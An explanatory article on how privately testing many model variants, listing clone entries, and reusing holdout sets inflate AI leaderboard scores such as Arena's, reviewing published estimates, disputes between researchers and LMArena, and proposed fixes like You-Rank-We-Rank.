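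In that case, the winner's published "95%" interval would contain the true score only about half the time. An ordinary 95% interval lies wholly above the true score 2.5% of the time. The winner's interval avoids this only if all 27 copies' intervals do, which has a chance of 0.975^27, or about 50%. With 10 copies, the winner's interval would contain the true score 78% of the time. If the variants really differ, with a spread of 15 points, the interval for the best of 27 would contain the true score about 89% of the time.

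Publishing only the best of several scores also biases comparisons between providers. Suppose two providers have equally good models, but one enters a single copy while the other enters 27 and publishes only the highest-scoring one. If all 28 entries receive the same number of votes, each is equally likely to score highest, so the provider with 27 copies has a 27 in 28 chance of coming out ahead.

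Publishing the number of variants would help, but it would not show how much of a score is luck. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, luck could account for anything from almost nothing to 13 points, depending on how much the variants really differ. A reader who could see all 27 hidden scores could estimate t² by calculating their variance and subtracting the part that comes from the limited number of votes. If the scores had a standard deviation of 16.3 points, t would be about 15 and the winner's luck about 5 points. If their standard deviation were only 6.3, sampling error alone would explain the differences, and the whole lead would probably be luck.

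Under selective disclosure, these scores stay private. Neither Arena nor Meta has published them for the 27 variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed to the score of whichever variant Meta released.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the variants' errors are independent, roughly normal and equally large, and that the provider picks the variant with the highest score. None of these assumptions is exactly true on Arena, and some departures from them make the bias smaller while others make it larger.

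Errors that the variants share reduce the bias. If all the variants met the same opponents, an error in those opponents' ratings would shift every variant's score by about the same amount, which would not help any of them rank first. When each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the bias for identical copies is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.25, the 12.7 points for 27 copies become 11.0. Shared errors matter more on fixed tests, where every model answers the same questions, than on Arena, where most battles have their own prompt and voter. Battles between two variants slightly increase the bias, because one variant's lucky win is the other's unlucky loss.

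Normal errors are a reasonable approximation after thousands of votes, because each score then averages over many separate outcomes. Arbuzov's model doesn't cover leaderboards based on pairwise comparisons, but the formulas for the best of N need only scores with roughly normal errors, and Bradley–Terry scores have these once there are enough votes. The approximation is poor with a few dozen votes, or for a variant that wins nearly all its battles.

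The true scores may not follow a bell curve either. The selection bias depends more on how many variants are close to the best than on how many were tested. If a provider has one variant 40 points ahead of 26 others, and each has 3,000 votes, errors will almost never change the winner, so its score will have almost no selection bias. If five variants are nearly tied at the top and the rest are far behind, the bias is about what it would be with only those five.

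Unequal vote counts favor the variants with the fewest votes, because their scores vary most. Suppose two variants are equally good, but one has 1,000 votes and the other has 3,000. By the formula in *Valuing Winners*, the higher score is too high by 5.1 points on average. Each variant wins half the time, but the average error in the winning score is 7.6 points when the variant with fewer votes wins and 2.5 when the other does. In larger groups, the less precise scores also win more often. Arbuzov simulated ten equally good competitors with different amounts of error, and the noisiest won 20.5% of the contests while the most precise won 0.85%.

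The formulas assume that a provider picks the variant with the highest Arena score, which produces the most bias on average for a given group of variants with equally precise scores. But a provider may also consider its own tests, cost and speed. The bias is smaller on average if it gives the votes only some weight, and there is no selection bias from the votes if it ignores them when choosing, even if it tested 50 variants.

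## How large the effect has been on Arena

Published estimates of how much private testing can raise an Arena score range from about 10 to 100 points. Some include only the effect of luck, while others also include real differences between a provider's variants. The estimates also assume very different numbers of votes. Outsiders have never seen the scores of the variants that Meta or Google tested, so the estimates come from simulations, resampled votes and a small experiment that Cohere ran with its own models.

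### The simulation dispute

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. They generated artificial battles for up to 50 variants, used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate Arena scores from those battles, and averaged the highest score over many runs.

Their paper gives two different results. In the summary that opens its section on private testing, 10 variants raise the highest score by about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, 20 variants raise it by about 50. These figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 variants should on average score higher than the best of 10.

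If the variants' measured scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain needs a standard deviation of about 65 points. The best and worst of the 10 would then typically be 200 points apart, and the best would beat the worst in 76% of battles. Such a large gap is hard to believe when all the variants are candidates for one release. The best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain needs a standard deviation of only 27 points.

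The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper. Arena's operators were replying to a claim of "100+ points", but the main text of the 12 May 2025 revision gives 50. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives no figure in points. The appendix also fits the lower figure. In its worked example, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. For 20 variants, the paper's approximate formula gives 51 points, and the exact formula from order statistics gives 39.

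LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily, and that the result came from this choice rather than from anything about Arena. The objection is correct but incomplete. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 20 variants gains 15 points over the average if the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 76 points if the standard deviation is 40. Singh and colleagues offer no measurement to justify their choice of 20 points. But LMArena was much better placed to provide one, since it holds the votes for every privately tested variant. It could have published the typical spread within a provider's family without naming the provider, but its reply gives no such figure.

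In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators also objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. The revised paper describes artificial battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the objection no longer applies. Using a bell curve would have made little difference anyway, because Bradley–Terry scores based on thousands of votes vary in nearly the same way.

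Arena's operator, LMArena, then ran its own simulation. It started from real Arena data, entered many identical copies of one model and measured how far the highest score rose above the true one. It reports a gap of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

That is a little below the 14 points that the formula for identical copies gives, and ties can explain most of the difference. If a quarter of battles end in ties, as they did for Arena's top model in November 2026, the 14 points become about 12. Errors in the opponents' ratings, which all the copies share, could account for the rest.

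The 11-point figure is credible, but the operators' description of it is less so. They call the differences "negligible" and an order of magnitude smaller than Singh and colleagues claimed. Eleven points is about a tenth of 100 but more than a fifth of 50. The figure also assumes 3,000 votes, and the same simulation should give about 13 points at 2,000, the number at which LMArena used to announce scores.

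Arena's 11-point figure is an estimate of how far a winning score would fall if voters judged the model afresh, assuming that all the variants were equally good. The 50-point figure is an estimate of how much higher a provider can expect to score than if it had released one of its variants at random. Arena's kind of estimate is the one a reader needs to judge whether a new model's score will hold up, but the other kind matters more to a competitor that could enter only one model, because it has to compete with the whole gain.

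If the variants differ, Arena's number overstates the effect of luck. In the paper's worked example with 20 variants, luck accounts for only about 4 of the 39 points.

When a provider picks the best of 20 finished variants, the public may get a better model by the voters' standard, but none of the variants has improved. LMArena is therefore too generous when it writes that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements".

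### Cohere's test with its own models

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the live platform. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that accepts images, without telling Arena they were the same. They stopped at two to limit how much volunteer effort they used. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

This gap is unremarkable given the published intervals. A model with roughly 1,000 votes has an interval of about ±21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 11 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 15.3 points, so two identical copies would end up 12 points apart on average, and 17 or more points apart about 27% of the time.

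Combining both sets of votes gives the best estimate of the model's true score, about 1,061. A provider could gain about 8 points over that estimate by publishing only the higher score, and would lose about 9 by publishing only the lower one. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the average gap would shrink from 12 points to 7.

LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals, which LMArena had shared with the researchers. The May revision includes them. LMArena's figures, which differ slightly, are 1,069 ± 27 for one copy and 1,054 (with margins of 18 and 22) for the other. By those numbers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 38% of the time. LMArena concluded that the intervals overlap, the variation is ordinary statistical noise, and there is no evidence that the rankings would differ.

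It is right about the noise, but overlapping intervals show only that the two entries could be equally good. Singh and colleagues already knew they were, because they had submitted the same model twice. Selective disclosure exploits ordinary noise, so a provider doesn't need an unusual gap between scores to benefit from it. The copies were several places apart when ranked by score, but a ranking that separates models only when their intervals don't overlap could tie them.

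However, the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the effect, because it consists of one pair, whose scores could just as easily have differed by two points or 30. The formula for the best of several scores gives a better estimate. The experiment is mainly useful as a check that real votes roughly fit the formula's assumptions.

Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong final candidates in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. On Arena, one scored 1,097, with margins of 29 and 25, and the other scored 1,059, with margins of 18 and 23. Nine models ranked between them.

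This 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Its standard error is about 17 points, so two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference is about 4 to 72 points.

The 3% figure holds only if the researchers did not pick the pair for its large gap, but they describe the scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two models obtained, and it is unclear what they chose from. If the scores were the highest and lowest of three equally good entries, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time, or about 12% with four entries. If they were high and low points from different stages of the voting, the gap would be even less surprising. The evidence for a real difference is therefore only suggestive.

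Taken at face value, the pair gives a rough idea of the spread that LMArena called arbitrary. Subtracting the part of the gap that sampling error would produce leaves a standard deviation of about 24 points between variants, close to the 20 in the paper's worked example. But a single pair is compatible with almost any spread, and this one may overstate it because of how the researchers chose it. The pair does show that voters can score two candidates quite differently even when internal tests don't settle which one the provider should choose. The higher score was 19 points above the pair's average, so choosing at random instead of taking the higher score would have lowered the provider's expected score by 19 points, including any part due to luck.

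### An estimate from resampled votes

Messing (April 2026) made a separate estimate from real battles in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The paper is mostly about the errors that arise when AI models act as judges, but it includes human votes for comparison.

Messing took 4,676 battles from a public set of Arena votes, chosen to cover creative writing, coding, factual questions and persuasion. He then bootstrapped the scores by repeatedly sampling from these battles at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. The standard deviation of the recalculated scores measures how much a score varies by luck. Multiplying it by the expected maximum of 27 standard normal draws gives the average gain from publishing the best of 27 equally good variants.

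The gain was 45 points in this sample, where the median model had 163 battles. Messing projected a gain of 10 points at 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard. That is about 21 times as many votes, so the square-root rule shrinks the gain by a factor of √21, or about 4.6.

When AI judges replace human voters, the gain can remain large even with many votes. Messing had three AI judges score the same battles, using five wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, the gain from the best of 27 was 56 points in the small sample and 41 at 3,464 votes. More battles average out chance differences in prompts and answers, but not the quirks of a particular judge, which a developer who can choose the judge and the wording can exploit. Averaging over all three judges and five wordings reduced the gain to 7 points at 3,464 votes, slightly less than with human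 voters. This makes the scores harder to inflate by luck, but not necessarily closer to what people prefer. The averaged judges agreed with the human voter in 72.5% of the battles in which both picked a winner.

Messing writes in the paper's discussion that taking the best of 27 inflates Arena scores by 56 points, but that figure is for the single AI judge in the small sample. The comparable figure for human votes is 45 points, which falls to 10 with a normal number of votes.

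The table compares the published estimates with the exact formula.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Votes per variant | Spread of true scores | Published gain | Gain by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 50 | 3,000 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Messing, human votes | 27 | 3,464 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Messing, human votes | 27 | 163 | 0 | 45 | 54 |
| Singh and colleagues | 20 | 3,000 | 20 | about 50 | 39, of which 4 are luck |

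The votes and spread in the last row come from the paper's worked example. The first three rows agree well once you allow for ties, even though LMArena had reason to want a small estimate and Messing was warning about manipulation. At a few thousand votes, luck adds roughly 10 to 15 points to the top scorer among several dozen equally good variants, or about 5 points if the variants' true scores differ by 15 or 20.

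Scores based on few votes are much less reliable. On the December 2025 Arena board, the first-place model had only 179 votes. By Messing's figures, the top scorer among 27 equally good variants with that many votes would score about 43 points too high. Nobody has shown that the provider chose its model this way, but if it did, the published interval of ±47 would not have told readers that the error was upward.

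The effect is smaller when a provider's variants share errors. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a lead by the best of 27 variants has to meet the same statistical threshold as a lead by the best of 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Compared with tests that use fixed questions, shared errors reduce the effect less on Arena, where even identical models get largely separate votes.

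### What a few points do to a rank

Users would barely notice a 10-point lead. It corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%, or 514 wins in 1,000 battles instead of 500. A 5-point lead corresponds to 50.7% and a 15-point lead to 52.2%.

These points can greatly affect a model's rank. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the top 15 models were within 34 points of each other, an average of 2.4 points between neighbors. If they were evenly spaced, 5 extra points would lift a model about two places, 10 points about four and 15 points about six. The leader was seven points ahead of the second model, so 10 more points for the second model would have reversed their order. About a week earlier, 15 more points would have brought the third model level with the leader. Cohere's experiment found similar crowding lower on the leaderboard, with roughly one other model for every four points.

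These figures assume that only one provider benefits. When competitors also publish their best scores, much of the inflation cancels out. With 3,000 votes per copy, the best of 27 identical copies scores about 13 points too high, and the best of 10 about 10 points too high. A provider that tests 27 copies therefore gains only about 3 points on one that tests 10, but about 13 on one that enters a single model. Private testing thus distorts the order among providers that test many models much less than the comparison between them and everyone else. Providers also have a reason to enter copies of a model deliberately, since the best copy's score will tend to be too high.

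These effects amount to a small number of votes. For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, turning one loss into a win raises the score by about 0.23 points. A ten-point gain requires turning about 43 losses into wins, or 1.4% of the model's battles.

Even fewer votes can change which model ranks first if someone picks the right ones. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top model in a set of 57,477 Arena votes by reversing three of them, and found that deleting five or adding nine would also change it. They built on work by Huang and colleagues, who, according to Messing, changed Arena's top model by dropping 0.003% of the votes.

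Such results depend on how close the leading models are. On WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by models, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to reverse 12 of 10,501 votes. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of human comparisons, they had to reverse 46 of 3,355. When they required a lower-ranked model to overtake a higher-ranked one by enough that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. Most of the fragile results were thus near-ties between models whose confidence intervals already overlapped.

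Random changes barely moved the ranking. The influential votes matter because the researchers searched for them, knowing how each one would affect the order.

A provider that privately tests many variants has less control than someone who can choose which votes count. But publishing the best-scoring variant always pushes the score upward, so it can change a model's rank when the same amount of random noise usually would not.

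Even without selection, many differences between neighboring ranks mean little. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. In 391 of the pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if each provider had tested only one model. The typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error. Hidden variants can make no practical difference to a claim that one model in such a pair is better, because the data already failed to support it.

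They matter for the few leads that appear statistically significant. On the same leaderboard, the third-ranked model had a significant lead over the next one, but that lead would no longer be significant if the provider had tried three or more variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead was large enough to remain significant even if its provider had tried 27.

In mid-November 2026, Arena's leader was 15 points ahead of the third model, with intervals of ±10 and ±6, so its lead was about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. That is good evidence of a real difference if each model was the only variant its provider tested. But if the leader was the highest scorer of 27 equally good variants, and had received no new votes since it was chosen, luck would account for about 10 of the 15 points. The remaining 5 would be less than one standard error.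 Outsiders do not know how many variants the leader's provider tried.

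## Ranking gains from submitting copies of a model

A provider can benefit from extra entries even when all of them are public. If it lists the same model twice under different names, and customers and journalists look only at its best entry, it benefits from whichever score happens to be higher, much as it would in private testing. Researchers use the term "clone" for a copy or near-copy that competes as a separate entry.

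When all entries are equally good, a provider's chance of coming first equals its share of the entries. If ten providers list one model each and one of them then adds four copies, its chance rises from 10% to 36%.

When scores are public, a reader who knows that two entries are the same model can average their scores, which removes the selection bias. But many readers won't know, and Arena gives every entry its own rank, without ties, so the luckier copy ranks higher.

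### When a copy pays

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, analyzed when submitting copies of a model helps a provider. Their assumptions deliberately favor the leaderboard. Voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, every pair of entries gets the same number of votes, and there is no private testing. Each provider has a fixed set of different models and decides how many copies of each to list, and the platform cannot tell which entries are copies.

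In the model, each provider wants to rank first on several leaderboards, which might include one for all AI models, one for those anyone can download, and one for those below a certain price. Each provider gives each leaderboard a weight, and its reward is the total weight of the leaderboards it wins. This explains why companies submit AI models that have no chance of ranking first overall, as OpenAI did with its downloadable models in August 2025.

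Adding a copy changes the provider's chances in two ways. The copy gets its own votes, so the provider has another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. The copy also becomes a new opponent for every other entry, and the extra battles shift all the fitted scores a little. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the provider, but it becomes small when there are many entries and many votes per pair.

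Adding a copy of a model helps a provider when the model has a real chance of coming first but another provider might win instead. Hays and colleagues define this condition with two numbers, ε and δ. There must be a set of leaderboards whose combined weight to the provider is at least ε, and on each of them the model must have at least a δ chance of coming first and other providers at least a δ chance of winning. They prove that for any fixed ε and δ, one more copy raises the provider's expected reward once there are enough entries and enough votes per pair. A copy gains nothing if the model has no chance of winning or the provider is already sure to win.

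The theorem requires many votes, but it also requires that whether a model will win is still uncertain. Luck matters less as votes accumulate, so fewer models remain in real contention, and the theorem applies only to those.

One step in the published proof overstates the gain. It assumes that the chance of two copies both outranking all rivals is no higher than it would be if their results were independent. But the copies face the same rivals, so a low score for one rival helps both. Against one equally good rival, each copy ranks higher with probability 1/2, and both do with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 under independence. The provider's chance of first place is then 2/3, while the step implies at least 3/4. The 2/3 also follows from Hays and colleagues' own formula for equally good models. A second copy still helps in this case, and the theorem is probably true, but the proof as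 written does not establish it.

### Simulated gains on Arena

To estimate the size of the effect, Hays and colleagues treated the scores on Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true scores. They simulated votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. For each model in turn, they added one to five clones, refitted the scores and recorded the rank of its best copy.

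Some models gained seven or more places from one clone. Additional clones raised them further, but each added less than the one before. The largest gains were on the specialized leaderboards for expert questions, coding and multi-turn conversations, where one clone raised some models by about eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The main text leaderboard had more, and models gained much less from clones there.

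The number of places gained also depends on how close together the scores are. With 1,000 votes per copy, a second copy adds about 6 points, which moves the model up six places if the models above it are one point apart, and usually none if they are 20 points apart. In the simulations, the very best and very worst models gained almost nothing, because scores are more spread out at both ends and a model that never falls below third place can gain at most two places.

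Clones therefore seem to matter more in the middle of Arena's rankings than for first place overall. A provider may still care about the middle, because a model ranked 60th overall could be competing for first place among small or cheap models.

### Asking providers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which removes most of the benefit of clones without having to detect them. It has four steps:

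1. Each provider ranks its own entries from best to worst.
2. The platform calculates Bradley–Terry scores from the votes as usual.
3. The platform lowers any entry that scored above one its provider had ranked higher. Each entry's corrected score is the lowest among its own score and the scores of all the entries its provider put above it.
4. The platform ranks all entries by their corrected scores. Ties within a provider follow the provider's own order.

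Suppose a provider lists two copies of a model whose true score is 1,450, and ranks copy X above copy Y. One copy happens to score 1,460 and the other 1,440. If X got the 1,460, both scores stand, and the provider's best score is 1,460. If X got the 1,440, the platform lowers Y's score to 1,440. The provider can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so the two outcomes are equally likely and its best score averages 1,450, the same as with one copy.

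Taking the lowest score is essential. The machine-learning conference ICML has tried a similar scheme for peer review, in which authors rank their own papers. According to Hays and colleagues, that scheme in effect averages the scores when reviewers disagree with an author's ranking. Averaging would give both copies 1,450 in the second case, so the provider's best score would average 1,455 and submitting a clone would still benefit the provider.

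Under You-Rank-We-Rank, with enough entries and votes per pair, a provider can gain almost nothing by doing anything other than listing each different model once, whatever order the providers submit. In the simulations, the average gain from a clone was about zero, although some models still moved up by as many as two places because of the new-competitor effect.

The method can also make the ranking more accurate. If providers rank their own models correctly, it cannot increase the largest error among the scores. In the simulations, it brought the ranking closer to the true one on all six leaderboards, often by dozens of swaps between neighboring models. The ranking usually stayed closer when Hays and colleagues added errors to the providers' rankings. The advantage disappeared only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

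The correction can only lower scores, so a provider with many similar models would be at a disadvantage. If a provider lists ten different models that are equally good, the one it ranks last receives the lowest of the ten scores. With 1,000 votes each, that score would be about 17 points too low on average. The accuracy guarantee allows this because it limits only the largest error on the whole leaderboard. More votes would shrink both the error and the disadvantage.

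Providers also have to know the order of their own models and report it honestly, but honest reporting isn't always in their interest. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. The company has no chance of coming first overall, but its downloadable model could come first among downloadable models. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model will also pull down the downloadable one, so the company would do better to rank the downloadable model first.

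Hays and colleagues offer two variants to deal with this. In one, the platform applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, so the closed model cannot affect the ranking of downloadable ones. This makes honest ranking the best policy for a provider that lists each model once, but two models can appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. In the other variant, the platform enforces a provider's order only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so a wrong order stops mattering once there are enough votes to separate the models. Private testing could also help providers learn the right order, as long as the published scores use only fresh votes.

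A harder problem is that real leaderboards add models continually, while the proof covers providers that submit all their models at once. Hays and colleagues point out that a provider could list a clone, see its score, and then insert another clone above it, repeating this until one scored well. This would work because entries lower in the provider's order cannot reduce the score of a new one at the top. The platform could require providers to place new entries below old ones, but a better new model could then never score higher than its predecessor. The current method therefore does not prevent adaptive submission.

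### How other entries change a score

Hays and colleagues assume that a single strength number fully describes each model. When this assumption is false, extra entries can help a model in a second way, which does not depend on luck and which more votes do not remove.

The reason is a link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all candidates and a candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below it. On a leaderboard, this amounts to ranking models by their average win rate against all other entries. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks alternatives in the same order as the Borda count if every pair is equally likely to be compared.

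The result follows because the fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every pair of models has the same number of battles, any two models face the same opponents equally often, so the one with the higher strength has more predicted wins. The model with more actual wins therefore has the higher strength.

A model's average win rate depends on its opponents. In the following example, model B beats model A in 56% of their battles, and both usually beat model C. Someone then adds an exact copy of C.

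| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average with three entries | Average after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 44% | 70% | 57% | 61.3% |
| B | 56% | – | 60% | 58% | 58.7% |
| C | 30% | 40% | – | 35% | 40% |

With three entries, B is first, about 5 Arena points ahead of A. After the copy of C joins, A is first by about 15 points. Voters' preferences between A and B are unchanged, and B still beats every other entry head to head. A moves ahead because it does better against C than B does, and results against C now count twice.

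This could not happen if the votes fitted the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, odds multiply along a chain, so B would beat C in 75% of their battles instead of 60%. With that win rate, no number of copies of C would put A ahead. The 60% can arise when voters want different things or when models are good at different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the votes but is left out of the fit.

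The extra entry helps most if it beats the rival and loses to the favored model, but the example shows that it doesn't have to beat the rival. A slightly worse version of A can be enough. Voters who prefer A to B may also prefer the weaker version to B, while those who prefer B rank both versions below B. The weaker version then wins some votes against B but few against A.

Arena's weighting of battles does not remove this dependence. According to Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the reweighting keeps scores unbiased no matter how often the platform samples each model. But a copy of C adds a new set of pairs, each with its own weight. Hays and colleagues note that the ranking may differ from the Borda count's when pairs have unequal numbers of battles. The weighting makes pairs count more equally, so it probably brings the two rankings closer.

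A ranking based on head-to-head majorities would keep B above A in the example. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), which analyzes multi-task benchmarks, points out that adding or removing other models does not change the majority comparison between two models. But majorities do not produce a ranking when they are circular, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

### Adding copies to stored votes

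In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this second route on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they searched for the entry whose copies would raise that model's rank the most. They then added up to ten copies of that entry, duplicated its stored battles for each copy, and recalculated the scores.

The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. Models rose most easily when several others scored slightly above them. Clones also gained most under this condition in the simulations by Hays and colleagues.

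These results are for perfect copies, which repeat every stored win and loss of the original. A real copy would meet new prompts and voters, so it would share the original's lasting strengths and weaknesses but not its luck. The difference could be considerable because the 55 models form 1,485 possible pairs with only about 67 battles each, which gives a pair's win rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The search picks the most helpful of 54 possible entries, so it will tend to pick one whose results were helpful partly by chance, and the duplicates repeat those chance results up to ten times. The 15 places are the best of many noisy results, so they probably overstate what a provider could achieve.

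Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, however. When Fleisig and colleagues repeated the analysis on datasets of different sizes, the gains were slightly smaller on the smaller datasets. They should have been larger there if luck were the main cause. For ethical reasons, they did not try to change models' positions on the live rankings, and Arena's main text leaderboard has far more votes than their dataset.

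They also looked for the same effect without adding copies, by removing whole families of models from the data and checking whether the remaining models changed places. Removing one family moved some models by one to four places. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest influence, probably because the strongest of them had been in more battles than any other model. One of Google's Gemma models ranked two places higher because other Gemma models were on the list. Removing the same number of battles at random could produce some of these shifts but not all. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that removing influential models can reorder many of those that remain. Ordinary decisions about which models to list or retire can therefore change the ranking of other models, even without any attempt at manipulation.

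As a defense, Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving more weight to wins by highly placed models. They adapted a version of the Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. A blend of 75% this weighting and 25% the usual fit reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. An even blend reduced the largest gain to 10 places and the average to 2.63, and it changed the original ranking less. With the new weighting alone, the average gain rose to 4.39 places.

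Other researchers have tried to make copies harmless by design. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method of fitting human preferences to train chatbots is sensitive to near-copies, and that a version which gives similar alternatives less weight is not. To use this approach, a leaderboard would need to measure how similar two models are, often without access to their internals. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses game theory to produce ratings that repeated entries do not distort. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) extends this protection to repeated prompts.

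These methods address the second route better than the first. With a limited number of votes, two copies of the same model have different records, and the provider can still cite the luckier one. You-Rank-We-Rank stops a provider from benefiting from the luckier copy, but the platform applies the correction only after fitting the scores, when the extra entries have already affected them.

### What Arena's rules leave open

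Arena's current policy makes the second route harder because it restricts the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models". A provider cannot list copies of another company's model just because its own model does well against that one. The restriction is recent, since an earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, required only that a model be generally available to the public. A provider can still list several of its own models, including weaker relatives of its best one. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, and it may raise their best model's rank even if they don't intend it to.

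The first route is less restricted. Arena's policy sets no limit on the number of public models per provider and does not explicitly forbid listing the same model twice. Arena may, but need not, retire older models in a series, which would limit how many near-copies stay in battles. A listed model must be available to the public for at least 30 days, and Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it publishes a score. A provider cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if the copy is doing badly, but a low-scoring copy does the provider little harm if readers look only at its best entry.

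No one appears to have shown that a provider publicly listed identical models to improve its rank. Cohere's two identical entries were private and part of an experiment. Separate entries for close variants of a model are common, however. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records entries for the same model at different reasoning settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before answering. Arena added Claude Opus 5 at its "high" and "max" settings on 27 July 2026, and GPT-5.4 with and without the "high" setting on 5 March. In September 2025 it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them.

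Users have good reason to want separate scores for a model's different settings, which can differ in quality, speed and cost. But each entry receives its own votes, so a provider that enters two settings with close true scores gets two chances to score high by luck.

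## The theory of reusing one test set

A provider that enters several versions of a model and publishes the best one benefits from luck, even if it learns nothing from the scores. It can gain more by using the scores to design its next submission. Researchers have worked out how much more for tests with a fixed set of items. The organizer of such a test keeps a holdout set, meaning data that participants may not train on, and uses it only to measure performance.

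A model's score on a holdout set is a fair estimate of its performance on other items of the same kind, provided the model was built without using that set. But each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. A participant who uses earlier scores to design the next submission builds that information into it, so the submission fits the holdout items better than new ones. The usual confidence intervals then no longer apply, because they assume that the model is independent of the data used to measure it.

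### Submissions fixed in advance

Let the holdout set contain n yes-or-no items drawn at random from a large population, and let a model's true accuracy be its accuracy on the whole population. If someone chose the model without using the holdout set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

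For k models chosen in advance, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

With 10,000 items, ε is 1.4 percentage points for a single model, 2.2 points for 400 models and 3.0 points for a million. The error scales as √(log k / n) for k models and n items, so an organizer can measure very many models on one holdout set if nobody chose them in response to the results. Blum and Hardt prove in *The Ladder* (2015) that no scoring method can improve on this rate in general.

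The union bound requires a list of models that could be written down before anyone sees a score. When submissions are adaptive, that list has to include every model the participant might have built under every possible set of results. Suppose a participant learns only whether each of k submissions scored above half, and then builds a final one. There are 2^k possible patterns of results, and each may lead to a different final submission. Replacing k with 2^k in the formula makes the logarithm proportional to k, so the bound grows like √(k/n). For 400 submissions and 10,000 items, this raises the bound from 2.2 to 12 points.

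A bound only limits how large the error can be. Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that produces an error of this order.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose a participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 lists of random answers to the 10,000 items and keeps those that score above 50%. For each item, the final submission gives the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

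The score of a random list has a standard deviation of ½ / √10,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The best of 400 random lists is about 2.97 standard deviations above the 50% average, so it scores about 51.5%. Picking the best of several noisy scores ordinarily has this effect.

The majority vote does better. About 200 lists score above half. Normally distributed scores that are above average exceed it by a mean of 0.80 standard deviations, so the kept lists are right on about 50.4% of the holdout items. For any one item, the number of kept lists with the right answer averages 200 × 0.504 = 100.8, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼) = 7.07. The majority is right when this number is above 100, which is 0.8 / 7.07 = 0.113 standard deviations below the average. A normal variable is above that cutoff 54.5% of the time, so the combined list appears to be 54.5% accurate.

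The participant can also use the lists that scored below half, because reversing every answer in a list that scored 49.6% produces one that scores 50.4%. The program Hardt used for the attack in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) does this, so all 400 lists contribute. The average number of right answers per item is then 201.6 out of 400, with a standard deviation of 10. That average is 0.16 standard deviations above half, so the combined list appears 56.3% accurate.

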